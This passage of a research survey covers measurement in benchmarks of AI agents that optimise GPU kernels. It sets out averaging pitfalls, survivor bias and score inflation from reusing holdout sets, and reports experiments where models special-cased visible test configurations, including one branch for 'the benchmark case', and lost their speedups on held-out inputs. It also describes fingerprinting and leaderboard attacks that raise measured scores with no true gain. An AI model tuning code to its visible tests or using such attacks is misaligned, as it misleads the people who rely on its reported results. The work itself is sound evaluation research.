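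These outcomes apply to whole tasks. Each task has eight held-out configurations, and the benchmark's correctness check requires a match on every shape, so adding configurations makes the measure stricter. A program with an independent 95% chance of passing each configuration has a 66% chance of passing all eight. The same programs could therefore have a conditional correctness of 66% counted by task and 95% counted by configuration.

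Gallego combines speed and correctness in a transfer rate. A search counts as a win if the final kernel is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations. The win transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{wins that also pass on the held-out configuration}}{\text{all wins}}$$

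Of Gallego's 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. This rate is easy to understand, but because it depends only on whether each kernel passed a threshold, it doesn't show how much speedup was lost. In a cryptographic task that sorts numbers into buckets, the speedup of Claude Opus 4.7's kernel fell from 8.36 to 1.18, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 6.87 to 1.02. The first counts as a transfer and the second as a failure, although both kernels lost about 85% of their speedup.

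### Two ways to average speedups

The size of the gap also depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean adds up the speedups and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root:

$$\text{GM} = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

If a baseline needs one second on each of two test cases, and the optimised program needs 0.25 seconds on one and 4 seconds on the other, the speedups are 4 and 0.25. Their arithmetic mean of 2.125 could be read as the program being about twice as fast, but the total time has risen from 2 seconds to 4.25. The geometric mean is 1, because the fourfold gain and the fourfold loss cancel out, but it doesn't give the change in total time either. Calculating that change requires adding up the running times, weighted by how often each case occurs in practice.

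A few very large speedups can dominate an arithmetic mean. On the 148 Triton tasks of Younesian and colleagues, the coding agent Cursor, using its in-house model Composer 2, had an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.59 and a geometric mean of 1.01. It matched or beat the baseline on only 40.5% of the tasks, so the geometric mean describes its usual result much better. One held-out shape with an unusually slow baseline can likewise turn a positive arithmetic gap into a negative one.

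A program that is incorrect on a held-out case has no meaningful speedup there, and entering the speedup as zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Researchers who use geometric means must therefore either leave failures out or assign them a value.

### Survivor bias

Suppose a program has a speedup of 4.0 on the visible configurations. Of ten held-out cases, it gets six right, with a speedup of 4.4 on each, and four wrong. The original program gets all ten right.

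| Treatment of the four wrong cases | Mean held-out speedup | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.40 | −10% |
| Count them as 0 | 2.64 | 34% |
| Count them as 1, as if the user fell back on the baseline | 3.04 | 24% |

In the first row, the program seems to do better on new inputs than on the ones its author could test, because the average excludes the cases where it failed. Younesian and colleagues calculate their gap this way, using only tasks where both programs pass. A small or negative gap in their results therefore describes only those tasks, and readers also need the conditional correctness, which is 60% in this example.

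A value of 1 is about right for a program that stops with an error, but even 0 is too high for one that returns wrong numbers without warning. The type of mean again affects the result: with failures counted as 1, the geometric mean of the ten cases is 2.43 and the gap is 39% instead of 24%.

Survivor bias also distorts comparisons between agents. Zang and colleagues average each method's speedup over only the operators it solved. Their highest speedup on operators from vLLM, 2.05, came from the small model Qwen3.5-27b with a single attempt per operator, which solved just one of the 50 operators (2%). Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 68% of them, with an average speedup of 1.02. Zang and colleagues warn readers not to rank methods by these speedups. Budanaz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two agents' speeds only on kernels that both solve, and they report the change in success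 rate separately. This makes the speed comparison fair, but it leaves out any kernel that one or both agents fail to solve.

Another option is to score the running time saved. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, do this for 32 CPU tasks adapted from scientific applications, such as simulations of airflow and molecules. Agents test their programs on a few public inputs, and a separate verifier scores the result on private ones. If T is the program's running time and B the baseline's, a correct program earns

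$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

A speedup of 2 earns 0.5, a speedup of 10 earns 0.9, and a program that is incorrect or saves no time earns 0. The benchmark's main score, Score@1, is the average of this per-task score, r. Liu, Li and colleagues also report a geometric mean of the speedups, in which failures count as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 on Score@1 by 67.4% to 59.4%, but Opus leads on the geometric mean by 3.94 to 3.83, because Score@1 gives little extra credit for very large speedups. Both measures treat a failed program, or one slower than the original, as equal to the baseline. Counting slower programs this way is reasonable for a user who can discard a bad result, but it would hide one of the main signs of overfitting, a program that runs slower than the original on new inputs.

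### Telling overfitting from a harder test

A lower speedup on a held-out case can mean that the agent's code is too specialised, or that the case has less room for improvement. Researchers can tell these apart by timing the starting program on the same case, checking how much faster the hardware could run it, and letting the agent optimise again with the case visible.

Timing the starting program is the most common check. Younesian and colleagues time both the starting and the new kernel on the held-out configurations. Liu, Li and colleagues alternate between timing the original and the new program in the same isolated environment. In *Metal-Sci*, a benchmark of ten kernels for Apple chips, Gallego (2026) found that the two programs need to run close together in time. Speed at a held-out size, as a share of the roofline, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions with the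 chip's temperature and cache contents. Gallego therefore retimed the starting kernels and all three models' final kernels in one session.

The results of that session also include the second check, the distance from the roofline.

| Task and model | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup | Held-out speed as share of roofline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 97% |
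| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | 8.5% |
| Fluid flow, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Fluid flow, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.06 | 1.16 | 93% |
| Forces between particles, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.6% |

The wave kernel had no room left to improve on the held-out grid, but the Fourier kernel clearly overfitted. It reached 8.5% of the roofline with a speedup of 0.23, which implies that the starting kernel reached about 37%. The other two models' kernels reached 42% and 45% on the same input.

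A roofline figure is not enough by itself to show whether a kernel could have done better. In the fluid-flow rows, Gemini's kernel reached 93% on the held-out grid, so Opus's lack of progress there was avoidable, even though its kernel looks close to the limit at 79%. In the later audit, Gallego attributes Opus's result to a cap it had set on the size of its thread groups, which helped mainly on the smallest visible grid.

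The particle task has the opposite problem. According to the roofline, Opus's kernel could run sixty times faster, but no model's kernel got beyond 2% of the roofline, probably because 512 particles are too few to use the chip fully. A program close to the roofline can't get much faster, but one far below it may also be as fast as anyone can make it. The fastest program any agent has written for the same case is a more realistic ceiling.

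The most direct way to tell whether the agent failed to generalise or the held-out case was harder is to rerun the agent with that case added to the visible ones, keeping the task and budget the same. If the original program had a speedup of 1.2 on the held-out case and the new run reaches 3, the original program was slower because the agent couldn't test that case. If the new run also ends at 1.2, the case was harder.

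None of these benchmarks does this in full, but Gallego's disclosure experiment comes closest. Gallego ran the search with and without the disclosure on the three cryptographic tasks whose descriptions had named the held-out configuration. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup was 2.31 when the description named the configuration and 0.68 when it did not. The disclosure included no timings from that configuration, so full feedback might have helped more. Two searches can also differ by chance, so the check needs several runs of each kind.

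### Variation between identical runs

Timing is the smaller source of error. Budanaz and colleagues time each program several times on each input and credit a speedup only if a rank test finds it significant at the 10% level; otherwise they record a speedup of 1. This rule changed 215 of 8,764 results. Timing errors can be much larger in less careful benchmarks. Budanaz and colleagues cite an earlier re-evaluation of four benchmarks, in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than their references over 30 timings.

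The agent's search varies much more. To measure this, Budanaz and colleagues gave two models the same four kernels and ran each combination 20 times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). On a string-search kernel at the default temperature, the speedups of Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 0.51 to almost 100 because different runs used different algorithms. Five runs used the textbook method and had a median speedup of 0.90, while four used a multithreaded lookup table and had a median of 79. Setting the temperature to zero narrowed the range for Qwen3.8-27B on this kernel but widened it for the other model, OSS-120B. Results varied little for a simple neural-network function, where PyTorch was already parallel and left less room for new algorithms.

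From these runs they calculate the smallest effect that a comparison can detect. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs, and each of two setups runs once on n kernels, the smallest detectable speed ratio is

$$\exp\left(\frac{2.8\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The formula includes √2 because results vary in both setups. The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With one run on each of 40 kernels, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.3 times for OSS-120B (σ = 0.41) and 2.0 times for Qwen3.8-27B (σ = 1.09). By the same formula, detecting a 10% difference would take about 290 kernels for OSS-120B and 2,050 for Qwen3.8-27B, or roughly seven runs on each of the 40 kernels for the first model and fifty for the second.

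The formula assumes that both setups work on the same kernels. When researchers compare one agent's scores on practised and held-out families, the tasks differ as well, so the smallest detectable effect is larger still. A test of program generalisation is less affected by chance because it times the same finished program on visible and held-out shapes, so the search adds no new variation. But a single program doesn't show how often the agent writes code that generalises.

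Liu, Li and colleagues measured variation from scoring separately from variation between agent runs. When they rescored unchanged programs, Score@1 had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Independent runs of the same agent varied by 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Part of the scoring variation came from programs whose correctness result changed. Ten of the 173 programs passed in one round of scoring and failed in the other, and seven of those produced errors close to the tolerance. The verifier draws new inputs for many tasks, so a borderline program can pass on one draw and fail on the next.

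They then tested how well one run per task can rank 16 agents. They drew 32 tasks at random from their set of 32, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between each pair of agents. They did this 10,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was clearly ahead of every agent from another company, and Claude Opus 5.5 was barely ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol in third place. Below them, no two neighbours in the ranking were distinguishable. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 64 of the 120 pairs, but these intervals don't include the variation between runs. Wide differences are more dependable. When eight agents ran three times each on an earlier version of the benchmark, the same agents came first, second and last in every round. Single runs would not be enough to establish a generalisation gap of three or four points on this scale.

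### Why families are the sample

More runs reduce the effect of luck in the search, and more tasks per family give a better estimate for that family. Neither provides much information about families outside the test. Solving one task in a family helps with the others, so a twentieth variant of matrix multiplication adds little.

Survey statisticians handle this with a standard formula. For N tasks in families of m tasks each, the equivalent number of independent tasks is

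$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between families. At 0, family membership makes no difference, so every task counts in full. At 1, all tasks in a family get the same score, so each family counts as one task.

With 10 families of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 200 tasks carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. Expanding every family to 100 tasks would raise that figure only to 33, whereas using 20 families of 10 tasks, still 200 in total, would raise it to 54. In the worked split above, the 24 tasks from four held-out families would be worth about ten independent tasks at the same correlation. The 0.3 is illustrative, and the true correlation may differ between agents.

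A confidence interval for new families has to reflect this. The usual method is a family bootstrap, which draws whole families at random, with repeats. Drawing single tasks instead usually makes the interval too narrow.

Repeatedly splitting the same set of families doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show this clearly in *Agents' Last Doubt*, though their agents use tools such as messaging and search functions rather than optimise code. They trained a small model, the controller, to choose an agent's next kind of action: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They divided 82 task families into training, validation and test sets in 120 different ways, keeping each family in one set, and trained a new controller each time.

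On the test families, the controllers scored an average of 0.0092 higher than the best fixed choice of action, on a measure that rewards finished tasks and subtracts penalties for costs and serious errors. They did better in 93 of the 120 splits, and the standard error over splits was 0.0016. This standard error understates the uncertainty because every split drew on the same 82 families, so extra splits reduced it without adding new families. A bootstrap over families gave a 95% interval of −0.0005 to 0.0374, which includes zero and is six times as wide as the interval based on splits.

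Liu, Jiao and colleagues then ran the same controllers, without retraining, on 89 task families they had not used earlier in the project. The gain was 0.0000, with a standard error of 0.0003.

They also checked whether the new families simply left less room for improvement. A perfect choice of actions would have gained only 0.0377 on the new families, compared with 0.1107 on the old ones. The controllers captured 8.3% of the possible gain on the old families. The same share on the new ones would have been 0.0031, about ten standard errors above the actual result. On the new families, the controllers couldn't identify the best action more often than chance.

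The weight given to each family can change whether a result is a gain or a loss. Liu, Jiao and colleagues tested several rules for handing control back to the original agent. Three of them raised the average score over the splits but lowered it when every family counted equally. The same choice of weights arises in code benchmarks whose families differ in size. An average over tasks suits a user whose work resembles the benchmark's mix, but weighting families equally is more appropriate for assessing performance on unfamiliar families.

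## The theory of score inflation under repeated testing

An agent that tries many programs and keeps the one with the highest score will usually report a score that is too high, even if every measurement is unbiased. Statisticians can estimate the size of this error when the programs are chosen without using earlier scores. When each program builds on earlier scores, the error can be much larger, and statisticians can only set limits on it.

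### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose three programs are exactly as fast as the baseline, and each is measured once with a normally distributed error that averages zero. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, use this example to explain why the option that looked best so often disappoints.

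The winner's measured score exceeds its true score by an amount that grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 standard deviations of measurement error for four to 1.77 for sixteen. If sixteen equally good kernels are measured with a standard deviation of 5%, the winner will look about 9% faster than it is.

The excess shrinks when the candidates really differ, because the best score is then more likely to belong to a good program than to a lucky one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this. If the true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, the best of K candidates overstates its true score by an average of

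$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here κ_K is the multiplier given above, which is 1.77 for sixteen candidates. If those candidates have no real differences, the overstatement is 1.77e. If their real differences are three times as large as the errors, it is 0.56e.

Scores contain error from the choice of tasks as well as from timing, because a benchmark's tasks are a sample and some agents will happen to suit them. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and about 0.9 points of that came from selecting the highest scorers. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

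### When each attempt depends on earlier scores

That estimate assumes that nobody changes a model after seeing its score, but an optimising agent changes its program in every round. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) explains why this breaks the usual guarantee. A holdout set (data kept back for testing) gives a fair estimate only if the candidate being tested does not depend on it. Adaptive reuse, in which an analyst uses one holdout result to decide what to try next, makes every later candidate depend on the holdout, even if the analyst never sees the data.

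An experiment on pure noise shows how reusing a holdout set inflates scores. Each of 20,000 records has 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label, so no method can predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst splits the records into a training half and a holdout half, then looks for attributes that correlate slightly with the label in the same direction in both halves. A vote among 500 of these attributes scores over 63% on both halves and 50% on new data. The correlations arise by chance, but because the analyst used the holdout half to select the attributes, the vote combines many chance correlations that are present in that half and absent from new data.

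In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) turn this into an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. A competitor submits k random lists of n yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least half, and takes the majority answer at each position. The combined list's score exceeds one half by an amount that grows as √(k/n), while picking the best single list would gain only about √((log k)/n). With 400 lists and 4,000 answers, a rough calculation gives about 52% for the best list and 57% for the majority vote. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack, the majority vote did no better than chance on 8,000 answers outside the leaderboard.

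Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, and the Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, both limit score inflation by restricting what each score reveals. Thresholdout compares a candidate's training result with its holdout result. It returns only the training result if the two are close, and otherwise returns the holdout result with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a set number of holdout results. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of holdout examples, so even a very large number of submissions does limited harm.

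A blog post by Hardt (2015), also called *The reusable holdout*, extends the warning to performance benchmarks that a company uses repeatedly to test changes to a system. An agent that times each new version of a kernel on the same visible shapes runs much the same risk.

### An upper bound from counting feedback

Gallego adapts this theory to a search for fast kernels. In the model, the benchmark draws a pool of N configurations independently from some distribution. A program receives a payoff on each configuration, with the lowest possible payoff for a wrong result. The theory requires a bounded payoff, such as speed as a share of the roofline, rather than speedup, which has no upper limit. B is the distance between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. The measured score is the program's average payoff on the pool, and the true score is its average over the whole distribution.

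The other quantity is k, the number of bits of feedback the agent receives. A reply with F possible values carries log₂F bits. If the agent learns only whether its new program beat the current best, each round gives it one bit.

The derivation starts with a single program written before the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, says that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than r with a probability of at most

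$$e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$$

An agent writes its later programs after the draw, so the inequality does not apply to them directly. But limited feedback can lead the agent to only so many programs. If we fix the agent's random choices, its first program is determined, its second depends only on the first reply, and so on. With one-bit replies, there is one possible first program, two possible second programs, four possible third programs and 512 possible tenth programs. Over ten rounds, these add up to 1,024 possible programs, including the starting program. In general, k bits of feedback allow at most 2^(k+1) possible programs, and this set is determined before the draw.

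Hoeffding's inequality therefore covers each possible program. The chance that at least one of them is overrated by more than r cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances (this step is called a union bound). Setting that sum equal to a chosen failure probability β and solving for r gives

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least 1 − β, no program the agent tries has a measured score more than r above its true score. This holds regardless of the agent's ability or intent. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use the same counting argument for data analysis in general in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies it in REUSE, a method that divides an allowance for error among all possible histories of decisions so that an agent can test each change to itself on the same benchmark.

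Gallego's benchmarks have three visible configurations per task and run for 10 to 15 rounds. The table shows the formula's results for ten rounds at 95% confidence. Gallego works out the second and fourth rows, and the other two follow from the same argument.

| What the agent learns | Bits of feedback, k | r with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one program, written in advance) | 0 | 0.71B | 150 |
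| Whether each program beat the current best | 10 | 1.33B | 530 |
| One score per round, rounded to 100 levels | 66 | 2.88B | 2,500 |
| Three full-precision numbers per round | 1,920 | 14.9B | 67,000 |

A score can't be wrong by more than its range, so r guarantees nothing when it exceeds B. The last row describes the feedback that Gallego's agents received. Its figure of 67,000 assumes that the agent still gets only 1,920 bits from the larger pool. Adding configurations lowers r only if the benchmark also summarises the results, because reporting a separate number for each one would make k grow in proportion to N and keep r near 14.9B.

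### A score that rises without any improvement

Gallego tests whether the upper bound is too pessimistic by constructing a fingerprinting attack that inflates a score at nearly the rate the bound allows. Suppose that configurations fall into m equally likely types, and that the agent can make a program better by σ on some types and worse by σ on others, for example by branching on the input's dimensions.

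The agent pairs the types. For each pair, it writes a program that is better by σ on one type and worse by σ on the other, and asks whether this program scores higher than a neutral one. The one-bit answer shows which type is more common in the pool. After m/2 questions, the agent writes a final program that favours the more common type in every pair.

The true score of this program is exactly that of the neutral one, because all types are equally likely in the full distribution and every gain comes with an equal loss. Its measured score is higher, because the pool happens to contain more of the types it favours. If N is at least 4m, the expected rise is at least

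$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

With 48 configurations of 12 types, each type appears four times on average, but by chance one type in a typical pair appears in about 2.2 more configurations than the other. Over six pairs, these differences add up to about 13 of the 48 configurations, so the measured score rises by about 0.28σ. If σ is half the payoff range, six bits of feedback raise the score by 14 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation gives a similar result, although the proof guarantees a rise of only about 3 points.

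For the same six bits and 48 configurations, the upper bound is 29 points. Both bounds scale as √(k/N), so no proof could give a much stronger guarantee from k and N alone. Gallego also used the language Lean to have a computer check each step of the proofs, taking two classical inequalities as given.

The agents in the next section's experiments did not use this method. They received full timings for each visible configuration, so they did not need to work out the pool's contents one bit at a time.

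### Why the attack fails on values that nobody can guess

A further theorem explains why a held-out value should be hard to guess. It covers programs that recognise configurations by exact value, with branches such as "if the width is 1024". If a program has at most L such branches, and no value has a probability above μ_max, the expected inflation is at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu_{\max}}{N}}$$

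A branch inflates the score only to the extent that its value is more or less common in the pool than in the full distribution. For a rare value, the difference in frequency is typically at most √(μ_max/N), and the program has only L branches to exploit it.

Gallego compares two ways to vary the Kyber task. The modulus comes from a short public list, so a few branches cover nearly every possibility and the attack works. The task's size could instead come from about 100,000 values, each with a probability of roughly 0.00001. For a pool of 2,048 configurations and a program with 128 branches, the inflation is then at most 0.018σ by the formula. The simulated attack on 128 guessable types gained about eight times as much.

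The theorem's proof requires a list of branches that does not depend on the draw, but an agent that can read the visible shapes can write its list after the draw. With three visible sizes out of 100,000, three branches would raise the measured score by the full σ and leave the true score almost unchanged, whereas the formula allows a rise of only 0.011σ. The theorem therefore applies to a hidden final test but not to a score on shapes that the agent can see. HPCAgent-Bench comes closer to meeting the condition during the search as well, because its scoring tool hides its inputs.

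The theorem also does not cover branches that test for a range. A condition such as "width below 5,000" covers thousands of values, so making each value rare does not help. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack based on ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one based on single values. Benchmark designers can't sensibly forbid such branches, because good libraries normally choose a routine by size. Code can also suit the visible data without testing for a value or range, and hiding the held-out value does not protect against that either.

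### How far the bounds apply

The upper bound assumes that the benchmark draws its configurations at random. Gallego's visible configurations are a fixed grid, so the figure of 1.33B applies to a benchmark that draws three at random, not to the one the agents faced. Gallego correctly argues that a fixed grid is worse, because the agent can recognise every visible case exactly and inflate its score by up to the full range. Adding more hand-picked shapes would therefore not create a guarantee. The bound also covers only the average over the whole distribution, so a program with no inflation can still be slow on a particular held-out shape.

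Even a tight guarantee would cover only new draws from the same distribution. If tests on 67,000 random matrix sizes certified a matrix-multiplication kernel to within 0.1B, they would not show how well the agent writes convolutions. A guarantee for new task families would have to treat each family as a single draw. For 12 randomly drawn families and one agent not tuned on them, the formula for a single fixed program gives a margin of 0.35B at 95% confidence. In practice nobody has a complete list of families to draw from, so even this wide margin is optimistic.

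Scores may not be inflated even when a guarantee is too weak to rule inflation out. Blum and Hardt re-analysed a Kaggle competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test samples, and the final ranking used another 8,400. Scores on the two sets differed by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because competitors used the leaderboard only to check whether a new attempt clearly beat their last one, in which case they would have learned about as little from it as from the Ladder.

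*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores a related explanation with AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent searches for a good method using a validation set, then passes a short prompt to a second agent, which must reproduce the result using only the training data. A short prompt can describe only a limited number of methods, so by the counting argument there should be little overfitting. The same agents could be made to overfit when they had access to the validation data itself. Kernel agents usually have such access, since they can read the visible shapes. "Pad the matrix to a multiple of 64" would fit in a short prompt, but a table of settings tuned for each visible shape might not.

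Hu and Tang measured inflation directly, though in prompts rather than code. In their main experiment, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round, and kept the best one if it improved the score. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Each round revealed only which candidate, if any, survived, or about 2.3 bits of information. For that much information, Gallego's formula allows an excess of more than 100 points with 16 items and about 27 with 256, so the measured inflation was far below the limit.

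Score inflation was still large enough to hide a complete lack of progress. When Hu and Tang started a newer Qwen model from an instruction that already worked well, the reported gains from loops with 16 test items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-classification tasks. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any change that raised the score. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used was more useful, and it took about a tenth as many evaluations as a search with 16 items. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang calculate that measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred unused items.

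## Controlled search experiments with a hidden configuration

In the study of 22 Apple kernel tasks introduced earlier, Gallego measured how often an ordinary search ends with a program that suits only the visible cases. The bounds in the previous section limit how far repeated testing can inflate a score, but they don't give this frequency.

### Two suites and one search loop

The tasks come in two suites. Metal-Sci has 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as heat diffusion, fluid flow and Fourier transforms. Metal-ZK has 12 from cryptography, many of them steps in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Both suites use Metal, Apple's language for GPU code. Training data contains far fewer finished kernels in Metal than in CUDA, NVIDIA's equivalent, so models are less likely to reproduce a memorised solution.

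Each task has three visible configurations and one held-out configuration. In Metal-Sci, the held-out configuration is a new size, which lies between the smallest and largest visible sizes in nine of the ten tasks. In Metal-ZK, the held-out configuration usually changes a parameter of the calculation too.

| Task | Visible configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Fourier transform | Cubes of side 32, 64 and 128 | Side 256 |
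| Random sampling | 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | 24 dimensions |
| Sumcheck | Products of two tables, arithmetic modulo one prime | Products of three tables, another prime |
| Lookup proof | Arithmetic modulo one prime | Another prime |
| Carry-less multiplication | 128-bit numbers | 256-bit numbers |
| Bucket scatter | Points spread evenly over the buckets | Over a third of the points in one bucket |

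A search starts from a simple working kernel. In each round, the model receives the task description, its last kernel and the best kernel so far. For each of the three visible configurations, it also receives whether the last kernel's output was correct, how long the kernel took and what share of the roofline it reached. The model then writes one new kernel. The new kernel's score is the geometric mean of its three roofline shares, or zero if any output is wrong. It replaces the best kernel only if it scores higher. In Metal-ZK, if three correct attempts in a row come within 15% of the best score without beating it, the prompt includes an instruction to stop making small edits and try a different structure. Most searches last ten rounds. The benchmark then tests the best kernel on the held-out configuration and never shows the model the result.

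Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran one search per task on an Apple M1 Pro chip, and 65 of the 66 possible searches finished. No prompt asked a model to exploit the benchmark.

### Sixteen wins that did not transfer

By the 1.05 threshold given earlier, 53 of the 65 searches ended with a win. Nine of the 32 wins in Metal-ZK and seven of the 21 in Metal-Sci did not transfer, 16 in total (30%). On the held-out configuration, ten of these 16 kernels ran slower than the starting kernel, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the same speed, with speedups between 1.00 and 1.02.

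A standard 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 20% to 44%. Allowing for the possibility that different models' results on the same task may be related widens it slightly, to between 16% and 44%. Neither interval accounts for Gallego choosing the tasks and held-out configurations by hand.

Only two of the ten slowdowns are large, with speedups of 0.23 and 0.34. The other eight lie between 0.88 and 0.97. Three of those come from Metal-Sci, whose held-out timings are too noisy to establish such small differences. On the heat-diffusion task, for example, Gallego reports that neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found a kernel that beat the starting one, so both searches ended with the starting kernel. Timed against itself on the held-out grid, it had speedups of 0.86 and 0.82 instead of 1. The five small slowdowns in Metal-ZK are more credible, because repeated timings of three compute-heavy starting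 kernels in that suite varied by less than 1%.

Gallego's audit sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Failed wins | Example | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the visible values | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code for a value the search never ran | 2 | Gemini, lookup proof | 36.5 | Wrong result |
| Method suited to the visible data or sizes | 3 | Gemini, bucket scatter | 6.87 | 1.02 |
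| No room for improvement | 2 | Gemini, number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Held-out value named in the task description | None (four counted as transfers) | Gemini, SHAKE128 hashing | 10.4 | 15.7 |

An AI grader, Claude Fable 5, assigned these causes from a fixed checklist. It had to cite specific code or measurements for each one, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second AI grader, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The split between causes is therefore approximate, but the total of sixteen depends only on the measurements.

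### Code tuned for the visible values

Sumcheck is a procedure for proving that a large sum is correct. One round of it multiplies d tables of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. All the visible configurations had d = 2. In its fourth optimisation round, Opus added a branch for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The branch used three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop, while all other values of d went to a slower general loop. Opus's kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, which had d = 3. GPT-5.5's kernel was 10.1 and 4.28 times as fast, respectively, so the held-out configuration could be sped up.

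Gemini's sumcheck kernel also failed (speedup of 7.27 on the visible configuration, 0.93 on the held-out one), but for a different reason. The held-out configuration changed both d and the prime, and Gemini had optimised multiplication only for the visible prime. Because both changed, the held-out speedup alone doesn't identify which change caused the failure.

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform, whose speedup fell from 2.95 to 0.23, has hand-written routines for lengths 32, 64 and 128. At any other length it uses the textbook formula, which at length 256 needs 256 multiplications per output. The starting kernel uses a fast algorithm with eight stages. If GPT-5.5 had kept that algorithm as the fallback, its kernel would probably have avoided the slowdown.

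To see when such failures begin, Gallego went back to three searches and tested each successive best kernel on the held-out configuration. At first the visible and held-out scores moved together, so the searches had initially found improvements that held more generally. Once the specialised code appeared, the visible score kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the kernels became slower than the starting kernel or gave incorrect results.

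Code can depend on the visible values without a branch that tests for them. One Metal-ZK task is carry-less multiplication, a form of binary multiplication used in encryption. Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each thread looks up partial results in its own table of 16 entries. For the visible configurations, the compiler inserts this routine three times into each thread's code, and the kernel is 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration needs the routine 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the registers, the fastest storage on the chip, and spill into slower memory. The results are still correct, but the kernel runs at 0.34 times the original's speed. Gemini and GPT-5.5 kept more general routines, and their speedups rose on the held-out configuration, from 3.44 to 4.13 for Gemini and from 4.25 to 4.49 for GPT-5.5.

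Gallego counts this as fingerprinting because the code's performance depends on the configuration. The second grader classed it with the methods that happened to suit the visible cases, which seems more accurate because the kernel runs the same routine for every input and never checks which configuration it has received. Opus also never mentions the held-out mode in its reasoning over the ten rounds.

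### Wrong results from code the search never ran

The lookup-proof task checks that every value in a list appears in a table. All its visible configurations use one prime, and the held-out configuration uses another. For the second prime, Gemini wrote separate code that replaces a slow division with multiplication by a stored constant, but the constant was off by five in about nine billion. No visible configuration ran that code, so the error didn't affect the score, and the search kept a kernel with a speedup of 36.5 on the visible configurations. GPT-5.5 used the same method with the right constant and achieved speedups of 46.0 on the visible configurations and 27.2 on the held-out one.

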